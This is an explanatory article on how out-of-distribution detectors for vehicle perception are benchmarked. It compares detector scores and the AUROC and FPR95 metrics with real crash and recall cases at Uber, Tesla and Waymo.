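# Validity of out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for hazardous inputs in driving and robot perception

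## Out-of-distribution detection and its benchmarks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing, while a trained machine-learning model is in use, that an input is unlike the data the model learned from. The task matters for perception models, the neural networks that turn camera or lidar (laser scanner) data into a description of the surroundings, because they give every input a label from a fixed list. If a road-scene model's only labels are road surface, car, pedestrian and cyclist, it will give one of them to a mattress lying in the lane ahead, possibly road surface, and possibly with high confidence. Neural networks often give high confidence to meaningless inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on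 random noise.

An OOD detector runs beside the perception model. It reads the same input, or numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer, and returns a score for how unfamiliar the input is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, write the rule as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the score, $\lambda$ a threshold and ID short for in-distribution. The OOD detector does not name the mattress, and in this basic form it does not locate it either. (Drawing boxes around objects and naming them is the work of an object detector, which is a perception model.) It only raises a flag, and some other part of the vehicle has to act on it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, describe the intended use in driving: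 the system warns the driver and hands over control when it meets scenes or objects that it never saw in training.

### Kinds of shift

In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data. In most benchmarks they are the test split of the training dataset. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from other sources, which the benchmark's designers choose.

An input can depart from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, it shows a class that the model has no label for. Under covariate shift, it looks different (rain, night, blur, another camera) but still belongs to a class the model has a label for. In the notation of the survey by Yang and colleagues, covariate shift changes only the distribution of inputs $P(X)$, while semantic shift also changes the distribution of labels $P(Y)$.

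Benchmarks also classify OOD test data by distance from the training data. Near-OOD data show unseen classes that resemble the training classes in content and style, while far-OOD data differ in both. The standard examples use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.

| Term | Training image | Test image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | a car on a dry road at noon | another car at noon, from the same recordings |
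| OOD | a street from the training recordings | a living room from a furniture catalogue |
| Semantic shift | a car in the lane at noon | a mattress in the lane at noon, same camera |
| Covariate shift | a car in the lane at noon | a car in the lane at night, in rain |
| Near-OOD | a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck | a photograph of a bottle from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 other classes |
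| Far-OOD | a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck | a handwritten digit |

The mattress involves a semantic shift with almost no covariate shift, because the camera, the light and the surrounding asphalt all resemble the training data. On the benchmarks' scale, it is therefore closer to the bottle than to the digit.

Mainstream work aims to flag only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because a classifier should still label a blurry image of a dog as a dog. The survey calls the detection of covariate shift controversial, except in high-risk uses such as medical imaging.

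### Four scores

The second-to-last layer of an image classifier outputs a list of numbers, the features $h(x)$. The last layer turns these into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Most of the common OOD detectors compute a score from the logits or features of a trained network, without retraining it. Papers differ on the sign of this score. In the formulas below, a high score always means "unfamiliar".

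The oldest of the four is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The score depends on how the model divides probability among the known labels. If the model splits it between "road surface" and "car" for the mattress, the largest probability drops and the score rises. If it assigns nearly all of it to "road surface", the score stays low. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that the largest probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but found that it tends to be lower for wrong and OOD inputs than for correct ones, which is enough for a threshold to be useful.

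Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the largest probability with a quantity called the free energy:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a temperature parameter, usually 1. The energy is low when at least one logit is large, and standard training lowers it for the training data. It is therefore high when there is little evidence for any known class, whereas the softmax confidence is low when no class stands out from the others. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of OOD detectors for plant-disease classifiers, points out that softmax normalises away the absolute size of the logits. Suppose the logits for road, car and pedestrian are 10, 2 and 1 on an ordinary stretch of road, and 5, −3 and −4 on the mattress. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the largest probability is 0.9995 both times,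 but the energy is −10 on the road and −5 on the mattress. Liu and colleagues give a real example of the same pattern. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to pass 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the softmax score missed an average of 51% of OOD images over six datasets, and the energy score missed 33%.

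The Mahalanobis score works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and then measure the distance to the closest mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

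The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. An input scores as unusual when its features lie far from the centre of every known class, even if the classifier is confident of its label. The full method also adds a small perturbation to the input and combines distances from several layers. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass, these additions raised the share of house-number images flagged from 54.5% to 96.4%.

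Class means describe the training data well only if each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this for learned features and had to reject it. Their own score drops the assumption. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, sorts the training vectors by their distance to the test vector, and takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest:

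$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

This score treats an input as familiar if at least $k$ training examples lie close to it (the paper uses 50 for CIFAR-10), whether or not those examples are near a class centre. The threshold is set using ID data alone, typically so that 95% of ID images are accepted. Across five OOD datasets, this method missed an average of 29% of OOD images, and the Mahalanobis score missed 38%. The rates varied widely between datasets. For example, the Mahalanobis score missed 9% of the house numbers but 84% of the images in Places365, a collection of scenes.

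All these formulas give one number per image, which is of limited use when the mattress fills a small part of the frame. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) adapts the nearest-neighbour idea to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. It compares the features of each image region with a library of training features and averages the distances to the $k$ closest, so the regions that cover the mattress get their own scores.

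All four quantities measure something other than whether an input comes from another distribution, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its critique on that gap. Logit scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and feature scores measure distance in a space that the network learned for telling its own classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score distinguished the dogs from the training classes barely better than chance. A road model that never needed to tell bedding from pale concrete could fail on the mattress in the same way.

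### How OpenOOD builds a test

Evaluating an OOD detector requires inputs that are known to be OOD. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on anomalies often relied on poor or proprietary data, and Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided this by reusing existing datasets. In this method, researchers train a classifier on dataset A and check whether the detector's score separates A's test images from images in dataset B. Every image from B counts as OOD, so nobody has to collect or label anomalies.

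OpenOOD is the best-known standardised version of this procedure. Yang, Wang and colleagues published the first edition in *OpenOOD* (2022), and Zhang and colleagues published the enlarged edition 1.5. Edition 1.5 uses the CIFAR sets, ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) still uses OpenOOD for its experiments.

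| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Basis of the grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 | image content |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | as for CIFAR-10 | image content |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | measured difficulty |

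For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlapped with the ID classes. They also left out two older test sets because obvious image artefacts made detection trivial. They tuned each method's settings on OOD images from classes that do not occur in the OOD test data. An extended "full-spectrum" test adds corrupted, restyled and re-collected ImageNet pictures to the ID side, so an OOD detector loses points for flagging a known class in an unusual style.

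In the first edition, Yang and colleagues state that near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in semantics, while far-OOD sets add an obvious covariate shift. A far-OOD test thus changes both the class and the style of the image, so one cannot tell from a high score which change the OOD detector picked up. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a cleaner comparison, since both are subsets of the same larger image collection.

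For ImageNet, "near" and "far" describe how hard a dataset has been for existing OOD detectors. Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets this way because they found it hard to say which other classes are semantically near to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes. OOD detectors' better results on far-OOD data there therefore follow from how the groups were defined. The labels can also change between versions. In the first version, the far group for ImageNet consisted of Textures, MNIST and SVHN, and excluded iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which version 1.5 counts as far.

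Two metrics summarise the results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input is scored as more unfamiliar than a randomly drawn ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive, which is OOD images for Zhang and colleagues but ID images in the first edition of OpenOOD.

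### The inference from benchmark to road

Many authors infer safety from such numbers, though they seldom explain the inference. Yang and colleagues write in the first OpenOOD paper that OOD detection can lower risk by "reducing exposure to hazards". Park and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 1.63% on their benchmarks and present their OOD detector as a practical solution for "robust real-world deployment". Such statements imply that a detector with a good benchmark score will catch hazardous inputs. This is a claim of predictive validity, which requires benchmark results to predict the results that matter in service.

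The claim depends on at least six premises. If any of them is false, the OOD detector may still detect the mattress, but its benchmark score is no longer a good reason to expect that it will.

1. *The score reflects recognition of what is new and not image artefacts.* Two datasets can differ in sharpness, compression or colour balance as well as in what they show. An OOD detector that separates them by such traces has nothing to go on when the mattress appears through the vehicle's usual camera.

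2. *Far-OOD results carry over to near-OOD.* Telling trucks from handwritten digits would have to predict success at telling road surface from a grey mattress. Authors who report near-OOD scores can do without this premise. Those who report only far-OOD scores cannot, and Zhang and colleagues note that most test sets in the earlier literature fall into the far group.

3. *Unfamiliar inputs are the ones the model gets wrong.* Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the detection of errors and the detection of OOD inputs as two problems, with separate experiments. A planner that brakes for anything solid may cope with a mattress that the model labels "car", and the same model may overlook a perfectly ordinary pedestrian at dusk.

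4. *Results on whole images hold for objects on roads.* A CIFAR or ImageNet picture usually has one main subject. The mattress is a small patch in a scene that is otherwise normal, and the OOD detector has to find it there. The first OpenOOD paper leaves object-level detection to future work and names autonomous driving as a field that would gain from it.

5. *The test anomalies are realistic and numerous enough.* Benchmarks with tens of thousands of OOD images give steady averages, but bottles and house numbers are not a sample of what falls off lorries. Real road anomalies are rare, and a test with a few dozen of them leaves a wide margin of error around any detection rate.

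6. *An average score tracks harm.* AUROC gives every pair of one OOD and one ID image the same weight. Missing the mattress at motorway speed costs as much in this metric as missing a plastic bag on the verge, and an OOD detector can raise its average by getting better at bags.

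## Inputs that have caused perception hazards

An OOD detection benchmark for vehicles has predictive validity if its scores predict how well a detector catches operational anomalies, the unusual inputs that a vehicle meets in service and that can cause its perception model to make a dangerous error. Crash investigations and recall filings describe some of these inputs. They also describe crashes in which the system handled an ordinary input badly.

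### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, carried lidar, radar and cameras. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

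| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
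| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, but the software failed to classify her or predict where she was going. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history, so it kept treating a person crossing the road as a new object with no known direction. It also treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the vehicle's path.

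The label "other" worked roughly like an OOD flag. It first appeared 5.2 seconds before impact and lasted for a second, but the planner had no useful rule for handling it, so a better OOD detector connected to the same planner might well not have changed the outcome.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had built in this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could trigger unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants of the woman's movement.

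The setting was fairly ordinary. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, the company allowed tests at night, and the road was dry and lit. According to the NTSB, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the design did not account for jaywalkers. Pedestrians were a known class, but she was in an unusual place and perhaps had an unusual shape, since the bicycle changed her outline. The vehicle's forward camera first showed her about two seconds before impact, so an OOD detector that used only camera images could hardly have flagged her earlier.

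The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the failure of the operator in the driver's seat to monitor the road and the system while she was looking at her phone. It did not attribute the crash mainly to perception.

### Glare, fog and dust

The clearest cases of covariate shift come from an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 with four crashes in which Teslas had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the investigation covered nine crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

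These vehicles already had a monitor for such conditions, Tesla's "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it missed common conditions that impaired visibility, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In each of the further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update to the monitor, which might have affected three of the nine crashes according to Tesla's own analysis.

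NHTSA's summary does not explain how the monitor works, so the crashes are not evidence against any particular published OOD detector. They do show that a monitor deployed on a large fleet can miss fog or glare.

NHTSA followed up by asking Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, and how long the driver then waits for an alert. It also asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. AUROC on a set of separate images measures neither time nor distance, so an OOD detector that recognises fog one second before a collision can get the same score as one that recognises it ten seconds before.

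NHTSA limits the inquiry to conditions the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside it because wipers and headlights can handle them. Much of what would count as covariate shift in a benchmark is therefore not a hazard in this sense.

### Barriers, poles and flood water

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has filed several recall reports with NHTSA. Most concern objects or situations that its vehicles detected in some way but handled wrongly.

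Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo vehicles ran into chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times, without injuring anyone. A chain across a driveway is the object in these records most similar to the mattress. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two. It also does not state whether the perception model had a label for chains or gates, though Waymo had identified such barriers as a weakness before NHTSA asked about them.

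A utility pole is a more ordinary object. In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle hit a wooden one at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score"
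- the pole was in the vehicle's intended path
- no other object nearby made the vehicle keep away.

None of these is unusual by itself. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for finding difficult driving situations, counts rare combinations of normal conditions among the cases that need special design attention. An OOD detector that scores one image at a time may miss such a combination if the image shows only an alley with a pole in it.

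Two other recalls concern hazards that the vehicles had detected. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes vehicles that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, but then drove on too early. In April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A flag for unfamiliar input would have added little in this case, because the vehicle had already detected the hazard. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted when and where its vehicles drive.

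The Tempe report also mentions an earlier incident in which an Uber test vehicle struck a bent bollard that leaned partly into its lane. If perception was at fault, this is the clearest example of a known object in an unusual form.

### Five levels of corner case

Researchers collect rare road situations and objects, known as corner cases, to test perception models. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into five levels, from pixel up to scenario, by how complex detection should be in theory. Heidecker and colleagues extended the scheme to lidar and radar. Their version, as *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) presents it, divides the lowest level into hardware faults, such as a dead pixel, and physical effects, such as dirt on the lens.

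Two more incidents illustrate the upper levels. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns vehicles that drove at speed in freeway construction zones. NHTSA (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Waymo vehicle struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child suffered minor injuries. The examples in the third column below come from Breitenstein and colleagues.

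| Level | What is unusual | Example | Comparable incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel | some or all of the image is unusable | the setting sun blinds the camera after a turn to the west | Tesla crashes in glare |
| Domain | the whole scene looks different | piles of snow line the city streets | Tesla crashes in fog |
| Object | an object is new to the model | a bear stands in a residential street | Waymo's chains and gates, possibly |
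| Scene | known objects appear in an unusual place or number | a storm has blown a tree onto the street | the pedestrian in Tempe; construction zones |
| Scenario | events unfold in an unexpected or risky way | a person steps out from behind a parked trailer | the child in Santa Monica |

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) describes these levels in OOD detection terms, with the pixel and domain levels as covariate shift and the object and scene levels as semantic shift. The scene level fits semantic shift less well because its objects are known. They act like unknown objects only if the model relies on location to recognise them, so a tree in an unusual place is not a corner case for a model that recognises trees anywhere. According to the NTSB, Uber's software did rely on location, since it failed to recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

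At the scenario level, the image may not contain the necessary information. A frame taken before the child emerged would have shown parked cars near a school. The right response was to expect a child there, but an unfamiliarity score does not tell the system to do so. Nothing in NHTSA's account indicates that perception failed.

The scheme also distinguishes novelty from danger. Breitenstein and colleagues list an open railway crossing that is absent from the training data as a novel scenario with no potential danger. Overtaking a cyclist is familiar but risky. Rahmani and colleagues add that an unusual object far from the drivable area is an anomaly but does not make the situation difficult for the vehicle. An OOD detector that correctly ranks these inputs by novelty would rank the two harmless inputs above the cyclist.

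### How the incidents compare with benchmark data

The incidents, except the one involving the child in Santa Monica, fall into four groups by input. The last column gives the closest category used in image benchmarks.

| Input | Incidents | Benchmark category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown object | chains and gates, possibly | near-OOD |
| Known object in an unusual form or place | the pedestrian in Tempe; the bent bollard and the construction zones, if perception was at fault | usually ID, because the class is known |
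| Covariate shift | nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog or dust | ID in most benchmarks |
| Familiar input misjudged | utility pole, school bus, flooded road | ID |

None of these groups closely resembles a far-OOD test. Fog and glare come nearest because they change the style of the whole frame. But a car in fog or glare still belongs to a known class, so flagging it as OOD would count as an error in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test. A chain, like the mattress, is closer to near-OOD data, though it fills far less of the frame than the subject of a typical benchmark image.

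Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe the mismatch more exactly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They distinguish the operating domain, the conditions in which the system has to be safe, from the part of that domain the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign recogniser for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain, while a rare European sign with few training images is inside it but outside what the model has learned. The training settings can also prevent the model from learning a particular sign. Handwritten digits and close-ups of textures are outside any road vehicle's operating domain, whereas the Tempe crash happened well inside Uber's, on a mapped route and in permitted weather.

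Mainstream benchmarks concentrate on unknown objects, and the records above contain no certain case of one. These records are too few and too selective to show that unknown objects are harmless. They cover eight investigations and recalls at three companies, six of them at Waymo, and became public because something went wrong or the law required a report. Objects that a vehicle handles safely, such as a mattress it drives around, don't lead to recall filings. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes that this may have led to under-reporting. The frequency of each kind of input is therefore unknown.

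The sorting is also uncertain because most of the filings give little technical detail. Uber supplied NTSB with comprehensive data from the trip, so the timing of the labels in Tempe is known to a tenth of a second. Waymo's reports on the barriers and the pole contain no perception logs and list the cause of the defect as "not reported". Without the sensor recordings, outside researchers cannot test whether an OOD detector would have flagged these inputs.

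## What AUROC and FPR95 measure

Without sensor recordings from the incidents, the case for an OOD detector usually rests on its benchmark results, which most papers report as AUROC and FPR95. Both metrics summarise the miss rate, which is the share of anomalies the detector does not flag, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold $\lambda$ makes the detector flag more inputs of both kinds, which reduces the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate.

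Let $D$ be the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) and $F$ the false alarm rate:

$$D(\lambda) = P(S(x) \ge \lambda \mid x \text{ is OOD}), \qquad F(\lambda) = P(S(x) \ge \lambda \mid x \text{ is ID})$$

Plotting $D$ against $F$ for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from (0,0), where the OOD detector flags nothing, to (1,1), where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve:

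$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 D \, dF = P(S_{\text{OOD}} > S_{\text{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_{\text{OOD}} = S_{\text{ID}})$$

Only the order of the scores matters here. Doubling every score leaves AUROC unchanged.

FPR95 describes a single point on the curve, and which point that is depends on the class treated as positive.

### Two meanings of FPR95

| Positive class | Position of the threshold | What FPR95 gives |
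| --- | --- | --- |
| OOD | flags 95% of OOD inputs | false alarm rate at 95% detection |
| ID | accepts 95% of ID inputs | miss rate at 5% false alarms |

AUROC is the same under both conventions if the sign of the score changes along with the positive class, but FPR95 differs. The two editions of OpenOOD use opposite conventions, so their FPR95 values are not comparable. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found the same inconsistency in older work. The energy paper by Liu and colleagues reports miss rates, while an earlier paper from Hendrycks's group reports false alarm rates. Becktor and colleagues say that such papers cite each other without making the difference clear.

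Researchers disagree about which class the founding paper, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, treats as positive. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) lists it among papers that treat ID as positive, while Zhang and colleagues cite it as their precedent for treating OOD as positive.

Recent papers still use FPR95 in both senses. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) define it as a miss rate. In *MorphSNN* (2026) it is a false alarm rate. Some definitions mix the two. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD as the positive class but sets the threshold where 95% of the ID data pass. Another survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines FPR95 as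 the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, which is a miss rate, but describes it as a tendency towards false alarms.

The ambiguity also affects work on driving data. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) reports that its method for object detectors lowered FPR95 from 48.3% to 17.7% on one OOD dataset, but its definition of the metric does not name the positive class. The 17.7% could be the share of unknown objects missed or the share of known objects falsely flagged. It is probably the miss rate, because *SAFE* follows the evaluation protocol of an earlier paper that Becktor and colleagues count among those with ID as positive. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) uses a clearer notation, FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, which names both classes (S-OOD stands for semantic-shift OOD).

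The two versions also require different data. A developer can find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs from normal recordings alone. Finding the threshold that flags 95% of anomalies requires a representative set of anomalies, which nobody has before the vehicle goes into service.

### Two OOD detectors with an AUROC of 0.9

Two hypothetical OOD detectors, A and B, have different ROC curves but the same AUROC of 0.9. Detector A scores 80% of anomalies higher than any normal frame, and the other 20% have the same score distribution as normal frames. Its ROC curve rises vertically to 80% detection and then runs straight to (1,1), so the area under it is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. Detector B scores 80% of normal frames lower than any anomaly, and the other 20% have the same score distribution as anomalies. Its curve rises in a straight line to full detection at 20% false alarms and stays there,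 so the area under it is 0.2/2 + 0.8 = 0.9.

| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 80% | 5% |
| FPR95, OOD positive (false alarms at 95% detection) | 75% | 19% |
| FPR95, ID positive (misses at 5% false alarms) | 19% | 75% |

The last two rows swap because the curves are mirror images. A paper would recommend B if it treats OOD as positive and A if it treats ID as positive. If the mattress is among the 20% of anomalies that A scores as normal, A will miss it at any practical threshold. But B misses 19 out of 20 anomalies at a 1% false alarm rate.

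An AUROC closer to 1 leaves less room for such differences, though the room shrinks slowly. If the detection rate is $D(f)$ at a false alarm rate of $f$, the curve cannot be higher than $D(f)$ to the left of $f$ or higher than 1 to the right, so the area is at most $f D(f) + 1 - f$. Rearranged, this gives a guaranteed minimum:

$$D(f) \ge 1 - \frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{f}$$

An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a detection rate of at least 90% at a 1% false alarm rate, but with an AUROC of 0.99 the detection rate at that point could be zero. These are worst cases, and most real detectors will do better.

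### One anomaly in 10,000 frames

The false alarm rate that a vehicle can tolerate depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 contains one, and that an OOD detector catches 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. In 10,000 frames it will raise on average 0.95 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 9{,}999} \approx 0.002$$

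or about 0.2%. At ten frames per second, that is one false flag every two seconds. Uber delayed emergency braking for fear of false alarms, and a planner that received this many would have to ignore nearly all of them. For half the flags to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 0.01%, roughly 500 times lower.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. A developer could require several flags in a row before the vehicle reacts, which would remove isolated false alarms. This would help much less with a shadow or a wet patch that looks odd for two seconds, because consecutive frames show almost the same scene.

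With its threshold just above the highest normal score, A flags 80% of anomalies and no normal frames. At any threshold, B is at most five times as likely to flag an anomaly as a normal frame, so no more than about 0.05% of its flags are anomalies at this base rate.

AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on the proportion of anomalies in the test data. Becktor and colleagues call that property desirable, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. For such data it recommends AUPR, the area under a curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against the detection rate. Because AUPR depends on the proportion of anomalies, the test set needs a realistic proportion. OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test has 45,000 ID images and 49,000 OOD images from the SSB-hard dataset alone. B would have an AUPR of 0.83 with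 equal numbers of ID and OOD images, but 0.0005 with one anomaly in 10,000 frames.

### The case for AUROC

AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it doesn't require a chosen false alarm rate. Researchers developing a new score seldom know what rate its users will accept. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) argues that an evaluation without a chosen decision boundary cannot be biased by that choice. AUROC values from different papers are also easier to compare, as long as the datasets and perception model match, because they don't depend on which class is treated as positive or on the ratio of ID to OOD images. AUROC is the standard metric on OpenOOD's online leaderboard, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no paper on OOD detection that left it out.

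AUROC is also a fair summary in the simplest case, where one OOD detector's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere. The detector with the higher AUROC is then better at every false alarm rate. If the curves cross, it is worse at some false alarm rates. Readers can only tell whether the curves cross from the curves themselves or from detection rates at several low false alarm rates.

### One threshold for all anomalies

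Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that a perfect AUROC only shows that at least one threshold separates the test images without error. They simulated two OOD detectors, each with an AUROC of 100%. One had a wide gap between its ID and OOD scores, while the other became unreliable when the threshold moved slightly.

Their second objection is that benchmarks often choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset. FPR95 does this by definition when OOD is the positive class. A vehicle in service uses the same threshold for the mattress, the chain and any other object it encounters.

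To show the effect, the paper compares two existing methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN rescales the logits, perturbs the input slightly and uses the softmax confidence. SNGP replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, on top of features that preserve distances between inputs. Each method used a single threshold, set to give a 5% false alarm rate.

| OOD dataset | Measure | ODIN | SNGP |
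| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny ImageNet | AUROC | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| | miss rate at 5% false alarms | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| | AUTC (lower is better) | 33.6% | 26.4% |
| House numbers | AUROC | 89.9% | 99.1% |
| | miss rate at 5% false alarms | 50.9% | 5.0% |
| | AUTC (lower is better) | 40.4% | 18.3% |

With the same threshold, ODIN missed 4% of one dataset and 51% of the other. When the threshold was instead set where the two error rates were equal on CIFAR-100, its misses on house numbers fell to 17%, but false alarms rose to almost 20%. Neither threshold gives ODIN's true miss rate for "OOD inputs" in general.

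AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, is the metric that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose. It requires scores between 0 and 1 and averages the areas under the false alarm rate and the miss rate, both plotted against the threshold:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 F(\lambda)\,d\lambda + \int_0^1 \big(1 - D(\lambda)\big)\,d\lambda\right) = \frac{1 - (\bar S_{\text{OOD}} - \bar S_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

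Here $\bar S$ is the mean score. The right-hand form follows because the first area equals the mean ID score and the second equals one minus the mean OOD score. AUTC therefore measures how far apart the two means are. It is 0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for an uninformative score.

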